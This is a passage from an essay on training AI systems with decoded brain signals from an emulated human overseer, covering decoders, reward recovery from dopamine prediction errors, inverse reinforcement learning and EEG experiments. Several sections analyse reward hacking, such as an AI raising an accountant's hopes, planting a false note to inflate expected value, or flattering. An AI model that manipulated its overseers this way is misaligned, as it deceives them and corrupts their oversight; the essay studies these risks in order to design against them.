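The choice of examples matters as much as the labels. If most of the wrong figures in the training letters are in letters with bad news, a decoder can score well by detecting bad news. The trainers need letters with all four combinations of right or wrong figures and good or bad news.

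The next step after fitting is to test a signature on people and situations that were not used to fit it. Some signatures do well. *A randomized proof-of-mechanism trial of TNF antagonism for motivational anhedonia* took a signature that others had trained to tell winning money from losing it, and applied it to healthy people deciding whether rewards were worth an effort. The signature separated high-value from low-value trials by about one standard deviation, while a comparison signature for unpleasant stimuli did not separate them. *Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing* reports tests on seven independent samples, which included adolescents and people with schizophrenia. A general signature of thinking about people's traits picked the right one of two conditions about 98% of the time. Signatures specific to thinking about oneself or about somebody else were right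 82% and 77% of the time, respectively. These lower numbers are probably the better guide to how well a signature could tell unease about a figure from unease about bad news, which is also a fine distinction.

A good test of a value decoder changes an object's value while keeping the object the same. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex that respond to an odour associated with a particular juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. Neurons that only detected the odour would have kept responding. Trainers could run a similar test by showing the accountant the same figure in two files, one where it is right and one where it is wrong.

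### What the activity means

Reverse inference means concluding from activity in a brain region that a particular mental process is under way. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) gives two examples involving the striatum. Researchers saw it become active when people punished cheats in an economic game, and concluded that punishing is rewarding. Others saw more activity there when mother rats suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine. Neither conclusion follows from the scans alone, because things other than reward may also activate the striatum.

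Bayes' theorem gives the strength of such an inference. If X is the mental process and A is the activity, then

$$\frac{P(X\mid A)}{P(\text{not }X\mid A)} = \frac{P(A\mid X)}{P(A\mid \text{not }X)} \times \frac{P(X)}{P(\text{not }X)}$$

Poldrack calculated this for language and part of Broca's area, a region known for its role in speech, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8% of those that didn't. The ratio is about 2.3, so activity there raises the probability that language is involved from 50% to 69%, or from 10% to only about 20%. The inference is no stronger for reward in the brain region that matters most here. *Functional differentiation in the human ventromedial frontal lobe* reports that, when that region was active, the probability that the study was about reward was only about 0.15 to 0.2, and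 even this may partly reflect how many reward studies the database contains.

Donoso acknowledges the problem but still considers reverse inference valid, as long as researchers measure and improve its predictive power. An emulation would help them do this. Poldrack found that the ratio rose from 1.7 for a cube 40 millimetres wide to 4.5 for one 4 millimetres wide, and single neurons are far smaller still. Operators could also estimate both probabilities using the letters they care about, instead of relying on a database of other people's experiments.

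The ambiguity can remain even if the circuit is read without measurement noise. Suppose the accountant's unease circuit responds to 90% of letters with a wrong figure and to 30% of letters without one, mostly because they contain bad news. If one letter in twenty has a wrong figure, then only about 14% of the letters that set off the circuit have a wrong figure. Better access could uncover a more selective circuit, but the operators would still need labels to know they had found it.

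### Intervening on the circuit

To find out whether a value signal affects what the person does, researchers change it and see whether choices change too.

In monkeys choosing between juices, some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode the value of each offer, some encode which juice the monkey chose, and some encode the value of that juice. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation disrupted the comparison of values without changing the offer values. Earlier stimulation experiments, described in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, linked the offer values causally to choice.

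Experiments in rats suggest the opposite. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) switched off the medial orbitofrontal cortex and found no change in how the animals chose between goods. They had already found the same for the lateral part. The inactivation was working, because the same rats did worse on a task in which each reward takes more effort than the last.

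The species and tasks differ, so the results may not conflict. The brain may also carry the same information in several circuits, in which case switching off one might change nothing even though it normally contributes. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, the dorsomedial striatum and part of the thalamus, and manipulating any of these can affect decisions.

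Operators of an emulation could test for spare copies by switching off every combination of candidate circuits. They could also run a more demanding test if they scale the decoder so that its values fit the formula for pairwise choices in RLHF. If they then nudge the circuit until the decoded value of one of two equally good letters rises by 1, the accountant should choose that letter about 73% of the time, up from half. A decoder that predicts choices but fails this test is probably reading a by-product.

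The accountant's unease would fail this test because it did *not* change the verdict, which is also why it was interesting. The useful signals are the ones that would have affected the choice under better conditions, so operators should rerun the moment with no queue of letters waiting. If the accountant now goes back, finds the wrong figure and changes the verdict, and suppressing the unease prevents this, then the unease was about the figure.

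### Recovering reward from prediction errors

Mineault and colleagues suggest a route that relies less on fitted weights, which is to calculate reward backwards from the prediction errors in the dopamine system. In the standard learning rule, the error at step t is

$$d_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here r is the reward, V(s) is the total future reward that the person expects from situation s, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Rearranging gives

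$$r_t = d_t + V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Trainers who can read both the error and the expectations can therefore calculate the reward. In an example with invented numbers, γ is 0.9 and the accountant opens a file with an expectation of 2. The AI then promises an excellent letter in a note, and the expectation rises to 5. When the letter arrives, the expectation falls to 0.

| Event | V before | V after | Error | Reward |
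|---|---|---|---|---|
| The note promises an excellent letter | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 + 2 − 4.5 = 0 |
| The letter arrives | 5 | 0 | −1 | −1 + 5 − 0 = 4 |

The promise was worth nothing in itself but produced a large positive prediction error. The letter was worth 4 but produced a negative error, because the accountant had expected 5.

Now suppose the trainers skip the correction and simply add up the errors, discounting each step. Every expectation in the middle appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves

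$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t d_t = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^N V(s_N) - V(s_0)$$

In the example, the errors add up to 2.5 − 0.9 = 1.6. The discounted reward is 3.6, and subtracting the initial expectation of 2 also gives 1.6. The AI can't affect what the accountant expected before it started, so subtracting that term doesn't change which way of working earns the most. But the AI can affect the final expectation. If the recording stops after the first step, the total is 2.5, so the AI earns more for raising the accountant's hopes than it would for delivering the letter.

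If the trainers can't read V at all, every guess at V yields a reward that fits the errors equally well. Any two of these rewards differ by a term of the form

$$\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where Φ assigns a number to each situation. Adding such a term to a reward is called potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it leaves the best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing actions, unchanged. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives some intuition for this: for several common algorithms, shaping a learner's reward has the same effect as starting the learner off with Φ as its first guess at the values. A bad first guess slows learning down, but experience corrects it.

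This justifies training on raw prediction errors only if Φ has the same value however a run ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows what happens otherwise. One ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ at 0.9, the shaped rewards are 109 and 900, so the learner picks the ending with no reward. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops. Trainers can't set an emulated accountant's expectations to zero, but if they can read V, they could subtract what remains of it at the end of the run, or keep the emulation running until the outcome is known.

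Brains also break the theorem's conditions in ways that are harder to repair. One is that V keeps changing as the person learns and forgets. Suppose the accountant breaks for lunch between the note and the letter, and the expectation drifts from 5 down to 3 without producing an error. The letter, still worth 4, now produces an error of +1. The errors add up to 3.4 instead of 1.6, so the AI gains extra reward because the accountant half forgot a promise. Grześ notes that shaping can tolerate a changing potential under mild conditions. But the cancellation requires each error to add the same number that the next one subtracts, and here the first added 5 and the second subtracted 3.

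V also depends on what the person believes. The accountant will have different expectations of two identical letters if one comes with a false note saying that a senior partner has checked it. So the letter and the client's file, which the trainers would naturally treat as the situation, don't determine V. The trainers could include the accountant's beliefs in the situation, but the AI's actions change those beliefs, and a run that ends with the accountant still holding such a false belief ends with a high V.

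Operators could stop the drift by freezing all learning in the emulation. But the accountant would then never learn to distrust the AI, and its hundredth broken promise would raise their hopes as much as the first. Mineault and colleagues add that the neurons in this system carry a mixture of signals that depend on internal state, so there may be several prediction errors, each with its own reward and its own V.

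### Working backwards from behaviour

The roadmap's other route is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which searches for a reward function that would explain somebody's behaviour. Researchers have usually inferred the reward from behaviour alone and compared it with brain activity afterwards. Mineault and colleagues suggest using the brain data in the inference itself, an approach they describe as underexplored. Existing IRL methods work only for problems with few possible situations.

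Some evidence from mice is encouraging. Markowitz and colleagues (2023) used recorded dopamine as the reward for a simulated agent, and the agent reproduced the transitions they had observed in the animals. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead inferred reward from the behaviour of mice and compared it with their dopamine. The match improved when the method allowed the reward to have a lopsided distribution. Shaping is one possible explanation for the simulated agent's result. If dopamine carries prediction errors, it is reward plus a shaping term, and an agent that learns from it should behave much as the animal does.

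IRL's basic difficulty is identifiability, meaning whether the data fit only one reward function or many. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what several kinds of data leave undetermined, even in infinite amounts. Behaviour does not determine shaping, which is mostly harmless, but it also does not determine how reward is divided among the possible results of an action. Suppose a letter has an even chance of winning a refund. The accountant's decision to send it might reflect rewards of 10 for success and 0 for failure, or 6 and 4, since both average 5. If the tax office becomes more generous and the chance rises to 90%, the averages become 9 and 5.8, and the trainers don't know which is right. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can make a reward learned in one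 environment almost arbitrarily wrong in another.

In principle, prediction errors would help here. The brain produces a separate error for each result, so trainers could compare the response to a won refund with the response to a refused one. If the accountant's expectations are accurate and stable, the errors determine everything about the reward except shaping. This is probably the best theoretical argument for adding brain data to IRL.

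Stated judgments do even better under ideal conditions. If a person compares enough short stretches of behaviour, and makes mistakes at exactly the rate the RLHF formula predicts, the comparisons determine the reward of everything that can happen. The mistakes help because how often someone picks the worse option shows how close the two options are in reward. Real people's mistakes don't follow the formula exactly, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. But brain data has to improve on the comparisons people really make, and its own assumptions are no more realistic.

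*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two reward functions can agree on the best policy and still rank the others differently. Training rarely finds the best policy, so a reward function that is right only about the best policy could lead the trainers to keep the worse of two flawed AIs.

All these results assume that the trainers know how the person turns reward into action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which includes the person's biases and lapses, and show that any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The smoker at the kiosk might value cigarettes and pursue them competently, or value quitting and pursue it badly. The smoker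 might even have exactly reversed values and a planner that always acts against them, because (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R).

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original, and some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as that the smoker wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Observing the smoker in more situations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the inference needs "normative assumptions" about what the person values or how they go wrong, and that these can't come from observing behaviour.

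An emulation lets operators see the computation that produces behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. That would rule out many absurd planners, because a brain that weighs options looks different from one that wants nothing. But it wouldn't show whether a smoker's craving circuit belongs to the reward R or the planner p. Somebody has to decide whether the craving is part of what the smoker values or an obstacle to it, and a complete wiring diagram is compatible with either decision.

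### Comparing one person's signal with another's

With a single overseer, the units of the reward don't matter much, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy the same. The units do matter when several overseers judge the same work. Suppose one accountant's reading is 2 points higher for a blunt letter than for a gentle one, and a colleague's is 5 points lower. If the trainers add the readings, the gentle letter scores higher. But if the colleague's brain produces bigger numbers in general, and the trainers divide them by 3 to compensate, the blunt letter scores higher.

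A person's choices can't determine the units of reward, because multiplying all their rewards by the same positive number leaves their preferences unchanged, even between gambles. Brain scans can't either. *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature* calls the fMRI scale arbitrary and specific to each site, and it rescales every score by the spread within each study before combining them. An emulation would at least report every brain in the same physical units, such as spikes per second, but that doesn't show that 20 spikes per second in one person's vmPFC means as much to them as the same rate does to someone else. If trainers give everyone's readings the same spread, they assume that everyone cares about letters equally, and a person who is hardly ever bothered will count as much as one who is often distressed.

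The same decoder may not even work for both people. *Effects of working memory and reward reactivity on externalizing behaviors* mapped where individual participants in the ABCD study, a large study of American children, showed significant activity. During a memory task, as many as 40% of them showed activity in the same spot. When they anticipated a reward, no spot in the cortex was active in more than about 5% of them, and when they received feedback about rewards, the maximum was 10%. A single child's scan is noisy, so much of this variation may be measurement error that emulation would remove. Still, Donoso counts individual differences among the main obstacles to using brain data, and trainers would be wise to fit and test a decoder for each overseer.

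### Errors from an imperfect emulation

Even an accurate decoder gives the wrong reward if the emulated brain doesn't feel what the original would have felt. If the reward R depends on the outcome x and the person's state s, an accurate decoder applied to an emulation with a faulty state ŝ measures R(x, ŝ) instead of the R(x, s) the trainers wanted.

If a missing chemical lowers every reading by 3 points, the fault is harmless because the better letter still scores higher. Faults do damage when they affect some letters more than others. For example, an emulation without stress hormones might notice a wrong figure as quickly as ever but feel none of the dread that bad news normally brings. It could be better than the original accountant at checking figures but worse at judging whether a letter is kind.

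Affect is especially prone to such faults because it depends so much on the body. Mineault and colleagues point out that part of the reward of eating comes from internal sensors that detect calories and fat. They also report speculation that the brain processes money through the same pathways as food, in which case leaving out the gut might distort how an emulation values money. The immune system may matter as well, but few emulation designs include one. *A randomized proof-of-mechanism trial of TNF antagonism for motivational anhedonia* describes a test of whether blocking TNF, a molecule involved in inflammation, could restore motivation in depressed patients with high inflammation. It reports that participants who had become more willing to work for rewards after two weeks also showed brain activity closer to the pattern for winning money, though this exploratory result narrowly missed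 the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051).

Leaving out neuromodulators is worse still. An emulation that treats dopamine as a fixed background level has no prediction errors to read. If an emulation releases dopamine at the right moments but gets its effects on other neurons wrong, its prediction errors would look normal, but its expectations would gradually become inaccurate. Calculating the reward requires both the prediction errors and the expectations.

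The labels can hide all this. An emulated accountant with damaged affect might still say "a bit uneasy" about the right letters. A decoder fitted to those reports would detect whatever activity precedes the words, and it would pass every test that uses more reports of the same kind.

A better check uses recordings of the original person. Before the emulation exists, researchers could scan the accountant reading a few hundred letters. Later they could run the emulation on the same letters, calculate the scan that its activity would have produced, and compare the two scans. A close match would be good evidence about the cortex but weaker evidence about the hypothalamus and brainstem, where groups of neurons with opposite functions can sit inside a single cube of the image.

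## Training an AI on the signal, and what experiments have found

Suppose the emulation passes that comparison and the decoder works, so that every letter comes with a number for how uneasy it made the accountant. The trainers still have to decide how to use the number in training. It could be anything from the AI's entire reward to a marker of which ratings to trust. A misleading signal does more damage in some of these roles than in others.

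### Roles for a brain signal

The most direct way to use the signal is as the AI's whole reward. Gallitto (2025) tried this with people in an fMRI scanner and called it reinforcement learning via brain feedback. A program adjusted what the participants saw, and its reward was their brain activity at that moment. It settled on images of maximum contrast at about 18 Hz, give or take 10 Hz between participants. This fits what neuroscientists know about vision, so the method looks like a promising way to find out what a brain region responds to. The result also suggests that an AI rewarded only for brain activity will find whatever increases that activity most, whether or not people like it.

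Donoso proposes several more limited roles for the signal, all of which keep the ordinary ratings. Trainers can add the signal to the rating, so that both count towards the reward, or use only its negative side, as a penalty. The AI would then lose reward for making the accountant uneasy but gain nothing for making them unusually cheerful, which removes one reason to flatter.

The signal can also act as a weight. When a reward model learns from people's choices, trainers can multiply each choice's contribution by a number w for how confident the person's brain was:

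$$L = \sum_i w_i \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(\text{chosen}_i) - r(\text{rejected}_i))}\right)$$

L is the loss, which training minimizes. If every w is 1, this is the usual way of fitting the RLHF formula. Suppose five accountants compare letters A and B. Three pick A with a confidence of 0.3 each, and two pick B with a confidence of 0.9 each. Without weights, the reward model learns that A wins 60% of the time. Weighting each choice by its confidence gives A a total of 0.9 and B a total of 1.8, so the model learns that A wins a third of the time.

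Weights can overturn a narrow majority, but if all five accountants had picked A, no set of positive weights could have made B win. Weighting is therefore a fairly safe use for a signal that would be a terrible reward. One candidate for such a signal is vmPFC activity at the moment of commitment, which Shapiro and Grafton found to track confidence instead of value.

The most cautious arrangement keeps the signal out of the AI's reward. The reward model learns to predict both the accountant's brain activity and their ratings, but the AI trains only on the predicted rating. Predicting both might help the reward model learn to detect features of a letter, such as a doubtful figure, faster than it would from ratings alone. Donoso suggests that this could make the reward model more robust. Signals of novelty or surprise could also be kept out of the reward and used to flag outputs for a second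 look.

### Measured or predicted, live or recorded

Each of these roles requires a number for every answer the AI writes. Trainers can measure the brain's response to each answer, or measure responses to a sample of answers and train a model to predict the rest. As with ratings in RLHF, most of the numbers will have to be predictions. A predictor takes little compute to run, but it is most likely to be wrong about answers unlike any in its sample, and training tends to produce such answers.

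With living people, trainers also have to choose between live and recorded signals. A live observer reacts to what the AI does as it learns. Recordings are cheaper and reusable, but they contain reactions to something else, so they can't show how a person would react to a new mistake. An emulation mostly removes this choice, because its operators can restart it from the same saved state and get a fresh reaction to any letter.

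### The objective term by term

For the version that adds the signal to the ratings, Donoso writes down what the AI should maximise. In simpler notation, it is:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) + \alpha\, b(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here x is a request, such as "tell this client that the claim failed", and y is the AI's answer. The AI's policy, π, gives the probability of each possible answer. E is the average over many requests and answers.

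The first term in the brackets is the score from a reward model trained on people's ratings. The second is the neural valuation signal b for that answer, measured or predicted, multiplied by a weight α. Setting α to zero gives ordinary RLHF.

The last term penalizes the AI for drifting away from a reference model with policy π₀, usually the AI as it was before this stage of training. The logarithm is positive when the AI is more likely than the reference model to give the answer, and negative when it is less likely. Averaged over the AI's own answers, the penalty is zero if the two models are the same and grows as they diverge. The weight β sets how heavily divergence is penalized. Standard RLHF includes the same penalty, partly because the reward model is least reliable on text that the original AI would never have written.

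Suppose that, for two answers to the same request, the reward model scores A at 0.8 and B at 0.6, while the neural signal is −0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. Before the penalty, the total reward is 0.8 − 0.2α for A and 0.6 + 0.5α for B. These are equal when 0.2 = 0.7α, so B has the higher reward once α exceeds about 0.29.

The AI doesn't switch completely from A to B at that point, because the penalty makes it expensive to abandon either answer. If R is the sum of the first two terms, the policy that maximises the whole objective is

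$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

So training multiplies the original odds of A against B by e raised to the difference in R divided by β. With β at 0.2 and a reference model that gives the two answers equally often, the AI ends up choosing as follows:

| α | R for A | R for B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 73% |
| 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 32% |
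| 1 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 8% |

A smaller β makes the AI favor the higher-reward answer more strongly. With β at 0.1, the AI gives A 88% of the time with no neural signal, but only 18% of the time with α at 0.5. The result also depends on the reference model. If that model gave A nine times out of ten, then with β back at 0.2 and α at 0.5, the AI would still give A 81% of the time, even though B now has the higher reward.

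The formula doesn't determine whether the switch to B is an improvement. If A is the letter with the wrong figure, the neural signal has corrected a bad rating. But the numbers could be the same if A is the letter that plainly reports the failed claim, and then the same α would train the AI to be evasive.

The formula doesn't give a value for α either. Donoso assumes that somebody has already normalised the signal into a meaningful number, but the choice of scale matters because doubling every neural reading has the same effect as doubling α. Trainers could try several values of α and keep the one whose letters people rate most highly. Ratings would then be the final standard again, and the neural signal would help the AI earn them. If the trainers believe the brain signal is sometimes right when the rating is wrong, they need another way to tell when, such as checking the figures.

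### Training on the process

All these arrangements use the brain to judge a finished answer or how far to trust one. Mineault and colleagues describe an alternative, brain-informed process supervision, in which the model learns to imitate the brain. Ordinary process supervision trains a model on the steps towards an answer as well as on the answer itself. The brain-informed version takes those steps from neural recordings. They considered the name "reinforcement learning from brain feedback" but rejected it because many of the methods use no reward and instead train the model to match data.

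The best-tested scheme adjusts a model's internal representations until they resemble the brain's. One way is to compare which inputs each system treats as similar. If a wrong total and a missing signature produce similar activity in the accountant's brain, and a rude sentence produces quite different activity, the model should learn to represent the first two as similar and the third as different. This method doesn't require matching individual neurons to parts of the model.

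Two other schemes are more speculative. A language model could generate "hidden brain tokens", predictions of what a person's brain would be doing at each stage of a problem, and then base its text on them. Or a program that searches through many options, as a Go program does, could learn to divide its time among them in proportion to the attention a human brain gives each one.

Donoso has a related proposal, called chain of thought from human brain. Signals from people solving problems in a scanner would guide a language model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before its answer. While the brain treats its current approach as reliable, the model continues along the same line. When reliability is low, the model starts an alternative, and when reliability is middling, it opens a smaller sub-problem to settle the doubtful step. Hard problems can take people days, much longer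 than a scanning session can last, so Donoso hopes to assemble long chains from short ones.

Matching representations has produced some gains in perception. Mineault and colleagues describe work by Moussa and colleagues, who fine-tuned three families of speech models on fMRI from people listening to stories. The models then relied less on low-level features of the sound and did better on tasks that depend on meaning. According to Donoso, studies of this kind have found improvements with recordings from as few as six or eight people.

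Moral judgment is much closer to what an overseer does, but the only direct attempt to train models on brain data from it failed. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used fMRI from an earlier experiment in which people read short scenarios and rated how moral or immoral each action was, from 1 to 4. The team trained four language models to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions, to answer questions from ETHICS, a test of common-sense morality, or to do both. The models had between 108 million and 864 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

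Adding brain data didn't reliably improve the answers. RoBERTa-large averaged 80.6% on the main test with brain data and 79.0% without, but its best score was slightly higher without brain data (91.8% against 91.4%), and scores varied between runs by far more than these differences. The largest model did worse on average with brain data, though the team ran it only a few times.

Karpov and colleagues also calculated a "brain score", which is the correlation between real brain activity and the activity predicted from the model's internal state. Training on brain data should have raised this score. For the largest model, it went from 0.271 to 0.273, and for the other two that the team scored, it fell slightly. So the models never became more brain-like, and the experiment can't show whether a more brain-like model would have better moral judgment. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there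 may have been too little data. They also conclude that nobody has yet clearly shown a safety benefit from fine-tuning on brain data.

Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) later tried the approach on reasoning in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*. They started from evidence that the human brain handles language and reasoning separately. If so, a model trained to match the brain's language areas wouldn't necessarily learn to think like a person.

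### Robots that learn from noticed mistakes

Most experiments that use a brain signal to evaluate an AI's actions involve robots and the error-related potential, a characteristic ripple that appears in a person's electroencephalogram (EEG) when they see something go wrong. An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The person doesn't have to press anything or try to respond. Iturrate and colleagues used EEG as a reward for a robot as early as 2010.

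In *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019) had seven people watch a simulated robot navigate around obstacles to a blue pillar. Every 1.5 seconds, the robot moved forward or turned left or right. During a 20-minute calibration session, a route-finding algorithm computed the correct move at each step, and a decoder learned to distinguish the watcher's EEG after correct moves from their EEG after incorrect ones. The robot then practised for 25 minutes while the decoder classified about 1,000 of the watcher's reactions. From these classifications, the robot learned which moves the watcher tended to react to as correct.

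The robot's final reward came from the task, not from the brain signal. The robot got 100 points for reaching the pillar, lost 100 for hitting something, and lost 1 for every other step. It learned almost nothing from this reward alone, because a robot moving at random hardly ever reaches the pillar. The habits it had learned from the watcher guided its early attempts, so it reached the pillar often enough to learn from the reward, and the researchers then phased the habits out. This worked for the five watchers whose decoders were right between 60% and 67% of the time, and failed for the other two, whose decoders were right 56% and 57% of the time. In tests with artificial feedback, 60% accuracy was also enough.

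A decoder that is right 60% of the time can still be useful, because random errors tend to cancel. If the robot makes the same move in the same situation 25 times, and the decoder's errors are independent, a majority vote of the 25 readings is right about 85% of the time. With a decoder that is right 56% of the time, the vote is right about 73% of the time, and reaching 85% would take nearly three times as many readings.

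Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, made the brain signal part of the reward. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a red can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. The arm received a reward of 1 − p, where p was the decoder's estimate of the probability of an error signal. The team combined this with rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions, much as Donoso's formula adds the neural signal to the reward model's score.

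Decoder accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%. By the last third of training, arms with the brain signal completed the task 39% of the time, while arms with only rewards for finishing and penalties for collisions never did. A third group also received a detailed, hand-designed reward for staying close to an ideal path, and completed the task 54% of the time. Kim and colleagues describe the brain-trained arms as comparable to this group. The results varied so much, with standard deviations of around 40 percentage points, that the real gap between the two is hard to estimate.

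The more serious problem is that the EEG came from 12 people who had watched a different robot, for a study published in 2019. The program replayed their recordings while training the arm. The recordings could only carry information about the arm's behaviour if the program chose an "error" recording when the arm did something wrong, so the program needed its own way of recognising errors. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can learn from an error signal as noisy as EEG, but not that people's brains would have reacted to this arm in a way that helped it learn.

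In a follow-up thesis on the same experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) varied the weight on the brain signal, which corresponds to α. The arm improved only gradually at a weight of 0.1 and did best at 0.7. This is unsurprising if the signal is a noisy copy of the right answer, because giving it more weight then usually helps. An emulated accountant's unease is only sometimes about the right answer, so the result doesn't justify giving that unease a high weight. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim (2025) again found that brain feedback sped up learning, this time when a seven-jointed arm had to reach past obstacles. But whether it led to a higher success rate than a simple reward for finishing depended on the weight.

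### From errors to degrees of success

An error signal shows only whether a mistake occurred, but trainers often want to know how bad it was. Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, looked for this information using near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the forehead to measure blood flow in the prefrontal cortex. Their 25 participants watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. When they watched, the program performed well at first and had roughly a 30% chance of switching to performing badly.

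The researchers labeled each moment by comparing the player's action with what ten near-optimal programs would have done. Across the test conditions, one of the decoders, a small neural network, scored about 77% at separating good play from bad, and 72% at separating good, poor and terrible play. Poor play was generally the hardest of the three to identify. Giving the network fewer and simpler statistics of the signal raised one of its scores from 72% to 86%.

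Blood flow takes five to seven seconds to respond, and a Flappy Bird player can make many moves in that time, so it is hard to tell which move prompted a reaction. The decoders also transferred badly between people and between games. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2026), the version published the following year, reports that a small amount of data from each new person raised the decoders' average scores by 17% for two categories and 41% for several. The team hasn't yet trained an AI on the signal.

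### Language models and image generators

*Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) comes closest to RLHF with a brain in place of the rater. The researchers used existing EEG recordings from 12 people who had read about 400 sentences from film reviews. They gave a language model, Llama 3, the text and EEG for pairs of sentences and had it pick the more positive sentence in each pair. It was right 82.9% of the time with both and 79.3% with the text alone. When the researchers replaced the EEG with random noise, accuracy fell to 75.4%. So the recordings contain information about the sentences, but most of the accuracy comes from the text.

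Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's choices to train GPT-2-large, an older language model, to write positive reviews. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts without a separate reward model. For comparison, they also trained versions on people's ratings of the same sentences and on the text-only decoder's choices. Another AI judged how positive the reviews were, and the EEG version did about as well as the other two, or slightly better. The results may have been so close because it is fairly obvious from the text whether a sentence is positive.

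The EEG-trained model also learned to be positive when it shouldn't have been. Given an opening that asked whether anyone really needed a 77-minute film on some subject, it replied "Absolutely!" and praised the film. This follows directly from the labels, which ranked every positive sentence above every negative or neutral one. Nobody asked the readers which sentences they preferred, and plenty of people would rather read an honest bad review than a gushing one. So the model learned what positive writing looks like, with a small contribution from the readers' brain data, but nothing about their values.

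Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, decoded a preference from EEG. Ten participants each looked at 130 AI-generated images and pressed a button to show whether they were satisfied with how well each image matched its description. The best decoder predicted their answers with 80.7% accuracy from EEG recorded before the button press. It was most accurate one to two seconds before the press and depended most on electrodes at the front of the head, so it was probably detecting the evaluation rather than the finger movement.

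The team then built a loop around the decoder. An image generator draws a picture, and the person looks at it. If the decoder detects dissatisfaction, another AI criticises the picture and rewrites the description, and the generator draws a new picture. The share of satisfactory images rose for all seven generators in the test. For GPT-4o's image generator it rose from 65% to 92%, and for the much weaker Stable Diffusion XL from 3% to 28%. Donoso cites this work as possible early evidence for using neural signals in alignment. But the loop doesn't change any model's weights, so the generators are no better for the next user.

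The comparison also favors the brain signal because the baseline is the first image. Suppose a generator satisfies people 65% of the time on every attempt, and the decoder is right 80% of the time about good and bad images alike. On each attempt, it accepts a good image with probability 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 and a bad one with probability 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07. If the system redraws the same picture until the decoder accepts one, then 0.52 / 0.59, or 88%, of the final images are good. Redrawing alone would account for most of GPT-4o's improvement. The same calculation for Stable Diffusion XL gives only 12%, so rewriting the description probably helped there. But the AI that rewrote it never received the EEG, only a signal to try again, which the person could have sent by pressing a button.

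Each participant judged every image twice, and Zhang and colleagues threw out the trials where the two answers differed, because hesitation produces a weaker error signal. That makes sense when building a decoder, but it matters a great deal for the accountant. Brain data might add something to what people say mainly when they are unsure or give an answer they don't quite believe.

### What carries over to an emulated overseer

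The mechanics of training would carry over easily to emulated brains, because a learning algorithm uses a number the same way whether it came from an electrode cap or an emulated neuron.

Emulation would also remove many of the practical obstacles, including the delay of blood flow and the blurring effect of the skull. Akinola and colleagues decided against using EEG as the robot's reward mainly because a person would have had to pay attention throughout a very long training run. The operators of an emulated watcher could restore it to a rested state whenever its attention flagged. The feedback could also be much more precise. Donoso suggests tracking annotators' eyes to match brain signals to particular parts of an answer, and an emulation's log would already contain the eye movements. If the accountant's unease rises at the third paragraph of the letter, the trainers could penalise only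 that paragraph.

The robots tolerated decoder error rates of up to 40% because the errors were largely random and cancelled out over many trials. That is less reassuring for emulations, which remove most random error but leave systematic error. Suppose a decoder misjudges only the 5% of letters that contain bad news. It is 95% accurate, far better than any decoder in these experiments, but no amount of repetition will correct what the AI learns from it about bad news.

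The signals themselves carry over least. In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer in advance and trained the decoder to recover it:

| Experiment | What the decoder looked for | Where the right answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| Akinola and colleagues | Noticed robot errors | A route-finding algorithm |
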